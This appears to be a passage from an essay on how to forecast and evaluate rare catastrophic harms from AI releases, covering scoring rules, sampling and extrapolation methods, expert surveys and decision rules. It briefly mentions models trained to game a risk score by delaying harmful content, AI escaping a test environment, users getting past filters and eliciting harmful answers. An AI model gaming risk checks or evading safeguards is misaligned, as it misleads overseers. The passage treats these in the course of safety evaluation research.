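$$(1-r)^n < 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad n > \frac{3}{r}.$$

It takes about 300 harmless releases to rule out a harm rate of 1% per release, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. At ten major releases a year, 300 releases would take 30 years and 3,000 would take 300 years. The calculation assumes that the releases are independent and equally risky.

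Automated tests are much cheaper than releases, but they also need many attempts to measure a rare failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a small language model with extra training to write a secure password-style check. Both the original and the retrained model typically produce no failures in 2,000 attempts. That result shows only that each model probably fails less than about 0.15% of the time, not whether the extra training helped. Establishing that it did took a few hundred thousand attempts.

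### How one incident can reverse the result

Say one forecaster gives every release a 1% chance of harm and another gives every release 0.1%. A developer that pays 5 to restrict a model, and would lose 1,000 from an incident, has a decision threshold of 0.5%. It should restrict every release if the first forecaster is right and none if the second is. Their Brier scores, however, are almost the same after a harmless release:

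| Forecast | Score if no harm follows | Score if harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.9980 |

Each harmless release favours the second forecaster by about 0.0001, and each incident favours the first by about 0.018. One incident therefore cancels the effect of about 180 harmless releases, or about 250 under the logarithmic score. After 100 releases, the second forecaster will be ahead if there have been no incidents, and the first will be ahead otherwise. If the true rate is 1%, the wrong forecaster has a 37% chance of being ahead.

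Estimates of decision value can be even less stable, because they depend only on the releases for which the forecast changed the action. Consider 1,000 releases with these calibrated forecasts:

| Forecast | Releases | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 5% | 90 | 4.5 |
| 0.5% | 900 | 4.5 |

Restriction now costs 60 and an incident still costs 1,000, so the threshold is 6%. Without the forecasts, the developer would restrict no models, because the average risk is 1%. With them, it restricts the ten riskiest models at a total cost of 600 and prevents one incident on average, so the forecasts are worth 400.

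But there is a 35% chance that none of those ten models would have caused an incident, in which case the forecasts would seem to have lost the developer 600. If exactly one would have caused an incident, they would seem to have saved it 400. Even after 1,000 releases, a single event determines whether the estimated value is positive or negative. The Brier score uses all 1,000 outcomes, and it has only about a 14% chance of wrongly showing negative skill against a constant forecast of 1%. In the influenza study by Gerlee and colleagues, one severe season had a similarly large effect on the best model's value.

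An evaluator could avoid this noise by calculating the value from the forecast probabilities instead of the outcomes. In the example, this gives 400 every time. But this method assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, which is what the track record was meant to test.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasts only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, journalists sought out the economists who had predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why judging forecasters only after disasters rewards those who always predict one.

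In one simulation, 10,000 outcomes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster makes the best possible prediction from the available information. Another, the "extremist", always adds 2.5 to that prediction. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist seems better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with the first forecaster's 1.35.

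Forecasts of harm from AI releases could produce the same reversal. If one release in 100 causes harm, a forecaster who always says 1% has a Brier score of 0.0099 over all the releases, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the harmful release alone, they score 0.98 and 0.25. A forecaster who knows that nobody will check the other 99 releases has an incentive to exaggerate the risk, since false alarms go unpunished, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out.

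Giving disasters extra weight creates a milder version of the same incentive. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the Brier score by ten whenever harm follows. A forecaster who believes the risk is $p$ then gets the best expected score by reporting

$$x = \frac{10p}{10p + (1-p)},$$

which is about 9% if $p$ is 1%. The multiplication has made a proper score improper.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by selecting cases according to the forecast instead of the outcome. For instance, they could examine every release that a forecaster rated above 20%, including those that proved harmless. They can also give more weight to the thresholds that matter for serious decisions, as in the scores for a stated range of costs. When Lerch and colleagues used a proper score that emphasised high outcomes, the better forecaster won by 0.018 to 0.575.

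These methods remove the reward for exaggeration, but they don't provide more disasters to learn from. In some of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary logarithmic score was better at detecting which forecaster was right than scores that emphasised the extremes. For harms that have not happened yet, scoring favours low forecasts rather than exaggerated ones, so a forecaster who said 0% every time has the best record.

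### Losses of very different sizes

So far we have assumed that every incident costs the same. But a "serious incident" might mean any incident that causes at least \$1 million of damage, and a yes-or-no score treats a \$1 million incident and a \$1 billion incident as the same outcome. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) shows how large an error this can cause when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous losses make up much of the total.

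The usual mathematical example is a Pareto distribution. If an incident causes damage of at least $K$, the chance that the damage exceeds some larger amount $x$ is $(K/x)^\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes enormous losses more common. For $\alpha$ above 1, the average loss from an incident is

$$K + \int_K^\infty \left(\frac{K}{x}\right)^{\alpha} dx = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\,K.$$

Taleb uses the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land. This pattern corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 1.16, which makes the average loss 7.25 times the minimum.

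Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an incident, and restricting it would cost \$20,000 and prevent all harm. A developer that assumes each incident costs \$1 million will restrict the model only if the chance of an incident is above 2%, so it releases the model. But the average incident costs \$7.25 million, which puts the correct threshold at about 0.28%. Releasing the model is therefore the wrong decision, even though the 1% forecast is perfectly calibrated.

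The track record is unlikely to reveal the mistake. With an $\alpha$ of 1.16, about half of the expected damage comes from the worst 0.5% of incidents, which each cause more than \$100 million of damage. A record of 20 incidents has a 91% chance of containing none of these, so its average loss would usually be much too low. The expected loss per incident also depends heavily on $\alpha$. It is three times the minimum loss if $\alpha$ is 1.5, and 21 times the minimum if $\alpha$ is 1.05. Nobody could estimate $\alpha$ well from 20 incidents.

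The cost-loss rule requires both a probability and an average loss. A calibrated forecast provides the probability, so Taleb goes too far when he concludes that calibrated probabilities are meaningless for most businesses because their gains and losses are so uneven. But a good record on yes-or-no questions is no evidence that a forecaster can estimate the average loss. Forecasters could at least give separate probabilities for damage above \$1 million, \$100 million and \$10 billion.

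There have also been too few serious AI incidents to tell whether the damage they cause follows a pattern like this. Taleb's heavy-tailed examples include earthquakes, wars and financial losses. An upper limit on the damage would make less difference than one might expect. If no incident could cause more than 10,000 times the minimum, the average would still be 5.8 times the minimum.

### Pooling cases

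Combining the records of several developers provides more data. If 20 developers have each made 15 harmless releases, together they have the 300 needed to rule out an average risk of 1%. This works if the releases' outcomes are independent and the releases are similar enough for one developer's record to be informative about another's.

Both conditions can easily fail. If all 15 of a developer's releases rely on the same filter, they may all be safe until someone finds a way around it, so their record is closer to evidence from one case than from 15. Risk can also rise as models become more capable. If 90 releases each have a 0.1% risk of causing an incident, and ten more capable models that follow each have a 5% risk, there is a 55% chance that none of the 100 causes an incident. That is higher than the 37% chance if every release had a 1% risk, even though each of the last ten models is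 five times as risky as that.

Even successive models from one company can differ greatly. According to Williams and colleagues, extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate of self-harm content hardly changed. The extremist figures are based on very few cases. An evaluator who pooled the two models would have underestimated GPT-5.1's rate of extremist content and got its rate of self-harm content about right, but could not have known in advance which estimate would be wrong.

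Evaluators can also pool different questions. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 unrelated events a 1% chance, about ten should happen. This tests whether the forecaster uses small probabilities sensibly, but someone who is calibrated on elections and company bankruptcies may still be badly wrong about AI.

### Precursor events

Safety engineers in other industries face the same shortage of accidents. Murray and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Nobody could check a new aircraft against that rule by waiting for accidents, so engineers break an accident into steps that happen more often. An event tree starts from an initial fault and follows its possible consequences, while a fault tree starts from the accident and works back to its possible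 causes.

A precursor is an event that completes some of the steps toward an accident without causing one. For example, one safety system at a nuclear plant might fail while the others keep working, or an AI model might escape from a test environment without doing any damage outside it.

In a simplified example, users get past a model's filter in 5% of releases, the developer's monitoring then misses the misuse 10% of the time, and the misuse leads to serious harm 20% of the time. The risk per release is

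$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. In 300 releases, the developer would expect 15 failures of the filter, enough for a rough estimate of how often they happen, but only 0.3 serious incidents.

The estimate assumes that the later steps are equally likely whether or not the earlier ones have happened. But users who can get past the filter may also know how to avoid the monitoring. If monitoring misses 80% of those cases instead of 10%, the risk is 0.8%. The developer with a threshold of 0.5% would then choose restriction instead of release.

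Harm can also occur in a way the developer didn't consider, and then a low count of the precursors it tracks is falsely reassuring. Engineers can test a pump or valve thousands of times under known conditions, but attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them. AI risk models are also hard to validate because data are scarce, and scarcest for the last steps before harm.

### Oversampling risky cases

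Williams and colleagues give an example of the limits of OpenAI's deployment simulation. If a catastrophic failure happens once in every 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one. To have a 95% chance, OpenAI would need to simulate about 30 million.

They suggest that future versions could use stratified sampling, which includes more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then corrects for the excess. Suppose the overall failure rate is one in 10 million, 1% of conversations are about computer security, and all the failures occur in these. The failure rate among security conversations is then one in 100,000, so a simulation of 1 million of them should contain about ten failures. Multiplying the observed rate by 1% gives an estimate of the overall rate.

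The correction works only if the sample includes the kinds of conversations where failures happen. If the sample covers only security conversations but just a tenth of the failures occur in them, the estimate will be ten times too low. Using half of the simulation for other conversations would give only about a 4% chance of finding a failure among them. Williams and colleagues add that sampling old conversations cannot reveal a danger that arises only with new tools or abilities.

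Researchers can also make failures more common by changing the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity to create unsafe versions of it. If an unsafe version is 200 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/200 of a failure in the estimate. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

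Reichherzer and colleagues tested similar corrections on programming tasks where they had measured the true failure rate directly. The corrections worked well when the altered model failed in the same ways as the original. In one task, the altered model produced none of the original's faulty programs, and the estimates were more than 60 times too low. In another, one estimate was 11 times too high because a single unusual failure had a very large weight. A developer that didn't know the true rate would have had trouble telling which estimates to trust.

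In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare behaviour without altering the model. They generate prompts at random, keep those that lead to the worst behaviour, produce variations on them and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. This probability applies to their artificial prompts, and they warn against treating it as an estimate for real use.

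### Extrapolating from frequent failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in tests. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that usually gets a refusal might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability and study how the highest such probability grows as the number of queries increases.

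An invented example shows the pattern these forecasts rely on. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries gets a harmful answer with probability $10^{-6}$, and the most dangerous of 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. With ten times as many queries, the exponent is a third closer to zero. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, the exponent will be about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000. The developer would therefore forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries has about a one in 60 chance of getting a harmful answer, although the worst query it tested had a chance of only one in 10,000.

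In practice, Jones and colleagues give each query with elicitation probability $p$ a score of

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

They assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above $\psi$ falls linearly as $\psi$ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, among other behaviours. With 900 test queries, 86% of their forecasts of the risk from the worst of 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

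The forecasts assume that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test. They also assume that the line stays straight, though it is drawn from only ten queries. A rare but dangerous kind of query may not fit that line. If it makes up one in 10,000 queries, a test of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a deployment with 1 million queries would include about 100.

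Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail on real prompts. They used messages marked as toxic in WildChat and predicted the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. They then trained models so that the pattern continues more smoothly, which greatly reduced the errors in their experiments. But they warn that a model trained this way may learn to get a better risk score without becoming safer, for example by putting the harmful part later in its reply.

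Jones and colleagues tested their method on deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation. They argue that this is only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but in one of their experiments the forecasts became more exaggerated the further they extrapolated.

If a developer's decision threshold is 0.5%, it can safely act on a forecast of 0.01% even if that forecast might be wrong by a factor of ten. It can't decide based on a forecast of 0.2% with the same possible error, because the true risk could be anywhere from 0.02% to 2%. The developer would also have to convert the chance of a harmful answer into a chance of actual harm, which none of these sampling methods can estimate.

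## Can a forecast of a one-off catastrophe be judged at all?

Decision value is an average over many decisions, and some people never make enough similar decisions for the average to mean much. Livezey and Mayes (2004), in *Value of climate forecasts with marginal to modest skill to real users*, pointed out that a user of winter forecasts decides only once a year. To be fairly sure of the benefit predicted by the cost-loss model, the user would have to follow the forecasts consistently for many years, and they doubted that anyone would. They found that forecasts had to be quite skilful, like those made during strong El Niño events, to be likely to benefit the user over a short run.

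A weather service can justify weaker forecasts if many people use them, because it can average over users instead of years. This doesn't work for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because all users would face the same event.

A single decision can still have an expected loss, but the probability used to calculate it is a degree of belief that can't be checked against a series of similar releases.

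Extinction adds another problem, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Take a forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is $p$ and reports $x$. If the Brier score counts only when people survive, the expected penalty is

$$(1-p)\,x^2,$$

which is smallest when $x = 0$. The best report is zero, whatever the forecaster believes.

### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. Its survey of May and June 2026 defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause one:

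| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

Without assuming a scenario, the experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that four leading AI models gave median forecasts of 0.47% and 6% for the same dates.

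Some individuals give far higher numbers. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks forecasts differ so much "because we are clueless" (interviewed in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030*, The Irish Times, 2026).

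### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

Checking forecasts that have already come due could help show whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI or other risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025.

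The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple forecast that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. These simple forecasts did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend forecast.

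Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate all technical progress.

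Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks. That may be because near-term skill is irrelevant, or because 38 questions, several on related subjects, are too few to reveal a modest relationship. Even a strong correlation would not have settled the matter. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, notes that short-term forecasters may learn habits, such as expecting things to change slowly, that mislead them over longer periods.

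The errors on AI progress do matter for one part of a risk estimate, the chance of rapid progress. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress up to 2030 will be either slow or rapid, and use the median expert's risk figures of 0.08% for slow progress and 1% for rapid progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should then put the risk by 2030 at 0.8 × 0.08% + 0.2 × 1%, or 0.26%. Raising that chance to 60% raises the risk to 0.63%. A good record on benchmarks is a reason to trust someone's estimate of how likely rapid progress is, but not their estimate of how dangerous it would be.

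The tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, as a substitute for outcomes that would take decades to arrive. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors may have understood their opponents' arguments better, or they may have held typical views and assumed that others agreed with them, as people often do. That assumption would have let them predict the group well without any special insight into the risk.

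### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against using these numbers. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

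Estimates from past cases depend on the reference class, the set of events that the forecaster treats as similar. Insurers can use accidents among similar drivers, and choosing different drivers might change the estimate by about 20%. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but none of these involved losing control of a superintelligent machine.

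We can't tell from the data which reference class is right for AI, and the choice can change the estimate by a factor of more than 400. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of harm in the next case at $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ harmless ones. If AI belongs to a class of 20 technologies that transformed society without causing a global catastrophe, the estimate is 4.5%. If it belongs to a class of 10,000 harmless inventions, the estimate is 0.01%.

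A theory can sometimes take the place of past cases. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects technical progress and government policy to a takeover by AI.

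Forecasts of such a catastrophe therefore rest on judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. An AI expert near the top of the range and a superforecaster near the bottom differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from a track record who is right, because standard scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate very small risks.

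In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event and report it, except that one never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, or about a trillion for the better Brier score.

These numbers are so high mainly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck dominates the comparison. If they predicted the same events, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%, and roughly 1,000 such events would be enough under either score. AI forecasters could answer that many questions, so we can detect exaggeration of small risks in general, even if we can't detect it for this one.

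Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the forecasts are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety research or forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom. In their view, governments should choose policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

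Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in October 2026, adding that quantifying forecasts is generally good and that Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. They object only to probabilities of existential catastrophe, which they consider no more rigorous than in 2024.

Defenders of forecasting reply that numbers make disagreements clearer than words like "unlikely" or "negligible", and that changes in a forecast are informative even when the probability itself is doubtful. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, for instance, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. This was a useful forecast of an unusual event, but the outcome was known soon afterwards, and the same forecasters had answered many other political questions.

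One reader of the essay made the stronger objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase it. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high.

I think the critics of these forecasts are right that no track record supports a particular number.

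Decision makers still can't ignore the question, because anyone who releases or restricts a model acts as if the risk were below or above some threshold, whether or not they state a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to public policy and accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

### When the loss has no limit

The threshold depends on the size of the loss, and people disagree about how large a loss extinction would be. Some count only the people alive today, while others also count everyone who might have lived in the future, which makes the loss extremely large or even infinite.

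Suppose that restricting a model costs $1 billion and removes the whole risk of a catastrophe. The cost-loss ratio falls towards zero as the loss grows:

| Loss | Decision threshold | Restrict at 0.08%? | Restrict at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | no | no |
| $500 billion | 0.2% | no | yes |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | yes | yes |
| $1 quadrillion | 0.0001% | yes | yes |
| no limit | 0 | yes | yes |

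Always restricting the model costs $1 billion, so forecasts of 0.08% and 1% lead to different decisions only if the catastrophe would cost between $100 billion and $1.25 trillion. If the loss is unlimited, the developer should restrict the model at any probability above zero, so only a forecast of exactly zero could change the decision. Using a forecast instead of always restricting can save at most $1 billion, while missing a single catastrophe costs the full loss.

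Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. The reasoning also fails if restriction has any chance of leading to extinction. Suppose that releasing a model has a two-in-a-million chance of leading to extinction, and holding it back has a one-in-a-million chance because a less careful competitor might take the lead. If extinction is infinitely bad, both options have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation can't show that either is better.

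Economists usually avoid this by giving the loss a finite value. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers will spend to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even without counting future generations.

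Assumptions about the benefits of AI matter too. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a realistically risk-averse planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the most powerful AI at all. But the possible gains may outweigh that risk if wealth keeps making people better off without limit.

### Would any plausible probability change the action?

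An evaluator can often answer this without knowing the true probability, by calculating the threshold and checking whether the plausible forecasts fall on both sides of it.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the US population, about 34 million people, and ignore deaths elsewhere. At $10 million per life, the loss is $340 trillion. If a safeguard costs $1 billion and removes a share $r$ of the risk, it is worth having when the probability of catastrophe is above

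$$\frac{C}{rL} = \frac{0.0003\%}{r}.$$

| Share of the risk removed | Decision threshold | Worth it at 0.08%? | Worth it at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0003% | yes | yes |
| 1/100 | 0.03% | yes | yes |
| 1/1,000 | 0.3% | no | yes |
| 1/10,000 | 3% | no | no |

If the safeguard removes at least a hundredth of the risk, the developer should adopt it whether progress is slow or rapid, and a better forecast of the catastrophe would not change that decision. If it removes a thousandth, the decision depends on the pace of progress. The survey figures cover AI as a whole, and a safeguard on one company's model may well remove only a tiny share of that risk. A developer might therefore learn more from studying how much risk the safeguard removes than from debating the probability of catastrophe.

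### Forecasting the effect of a safeguard

Conditional forecasts are one way to estimate a safeguard's effect. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a study of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

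If a set of safeguards cut the 1.5% to 0.5%, it would prevent an average of 1,000 deaths a year, a benefit of $10 billion at $10 million per death. A government could compare that benefit with the cost of the safeguards.

Forecasts of a catastrophe have to isolate the effect of the safeguard. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains that a forecast of what will happen if someone acts can differ from a forecast of what the action will cause. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous, and developers put strong safeguards on 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others. The safeguards halve the risk of a disaster, from 4% to 2% for dangerous models and from 0.2% to 0.1% for the rest. Yet the average risk is 1.8% for models with strong safeguards and 0.6% for models without them, so a perfectly accurate forecast of what happens if a model has strong safeguards would make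 them look harmful.

In a simulated world, researchers can observe both outcomes, which is impossible for a real model. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Skill at the game may not carry over to AI policy, but the test would at least show whether a forecaster can tell the two kinds of question apart.

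In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes using conditional forecasts to trigger regulation. AI forecasters with access to a developer's code and research notes would estimate the chance of specific disasters if the developer's work continued as planned, and regulators would step in when that chance passed a threshold. Abaluck does not set the threshold, but says that a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. He accepts that a high forecast would show only that some action was needed, not which one.

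### Intermediate events and the quality of the reasoning

Abaluck wants to test these forecasters first on more frequent events, such as security incidents that fall short of disaster. Harford also sees an advantage in forecasting smaller losses, because people can observe them and might learn something about larger risks.

The median expert in the institute's 2026 survey gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the experts thought there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031. Together these figures imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, which is high enough to check within a few years.

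A smaller event is evidence that a catastrophe is coming only if the event is more likely when one is. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe this century at 20%, and gives a major accident by 2031 an 18% chance if the catastrophe is coming and a 15% chance if it isn't. If the accident happened, the forecaster should raise the estimated risk of catastrophe only from 20% to 23%. Accidents caused by faulty AI in power grids might be similarly weak evidence, since they could happen whether or not people were about to lose control of more capable systems.

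Good intermediate questions are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for them by 22 people in two groups. One group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. They looked for the questions with answers by 2030 that would do most to change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

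Evaluators can also examine the reasoning behind a forecast, for example by checking whether its parts fit together. In September 2026 the institute's four AI models put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% over the next 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. That implies an average risk of about 0.14% a year after the first 12 months, 14 times the first-year figure. The increase could be reasonable if AI will soon be far more capable, but anyone relying on the forecast should ask what expected changes explain it.

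Agreement between forecasters is a poorer test. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did. However, the participants had to match the forecasts of superforecasters who were themselves scored on real outcomes, and nobody can score extinction forecasts that way. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters can now copy the medians from the 2022 tournament.

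Even a well-reasoned forecast may leave out what the decision maker most needs to know. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask what kinds of computer would supply it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would have left the company unprepared for laptops and games consoles.

### Choosing without a single probability

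Some decision rules don't require a probability. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) says that almost all decision theorists accept ruling out any action that is never better than some other action and sometimes worse. Several actions usually remain, and there is no single best way to choose between them.

One option is to minimise the largest possible regret. The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best action in the same circumstances. In the earlier release example, restriction costs 20 and prevents four-fifths of a loss of 1,000. Suppose that a delay long enough to remove the risk now costs 150.

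| Action | Expense if the model is harmless | Expense if it would cause an incident | Highest expense | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 |
| Restricted release | 20 | 220 | 220 | 70 |
| Delay | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Restricted release has the lowest maximum regret. If the model is harmless, the developer wastes 20, and if it is dangerous, the developer spends 70 more than it would have by delaying. A developer that wanted only to minimize its worst possible expense would delay instead. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse these two rules, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases.

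Minimax regret still depends on the size of the loss. If an incident caused a loss of more than 1,400 instead of 1,000, delay would have the lowest maximum regret, as it always would with an unlimited loss. The result also depends on which possibilities the developer includes. If delay might allow a careless competitor to cause the same incident, delay could have the highest maximum regret.

Minimax regret can be combined with probabilities where these are credible. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy, using 100 models of the climate and the economy. Within each model, it uses probabilities to average over uncertain numbers. It doesn't assign probabilities to the models themselves, so it selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them.

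One could treat the two sides of the AI dispute the same way. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and a safety programme costs 10 and halves the risk. If the sceptics' 0.12% is right, the programme prevents an expected loss of 0.6, so adopting it loses a net 9.4. If the other group's 20% is right, it prevents an expected loss of 100, so rejecting it forgoes a net gain of 90. Adopting the programme therefore has the smaller maximum regret, and one can work this out without deciding which group is right.

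### Judging one decision by its outcome

People tend to think better of a decision if it turned out well, which psychologists call outcome bias. For a rare catastrophe, this bias nearly always favours taking the risk. Suppose ten developers each release a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, when none should have accepted more than 0.5%. There is a 60% chance that no disaster occurs, in which case all ten developers will seem to have been right, and a developer that delayed a similar model will seem to have wasted its money.

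The same caution applies to the forecasts. Suppose someone today thinks the chance of extinction from AI within a decade is either 10%, which is close to Hubinger's figure, or 0.1%, and considers the two equally likely. If humanity survives to 2036, that person should lower their probability that the 10% figure was right only slightly, from 50% to about 47%.
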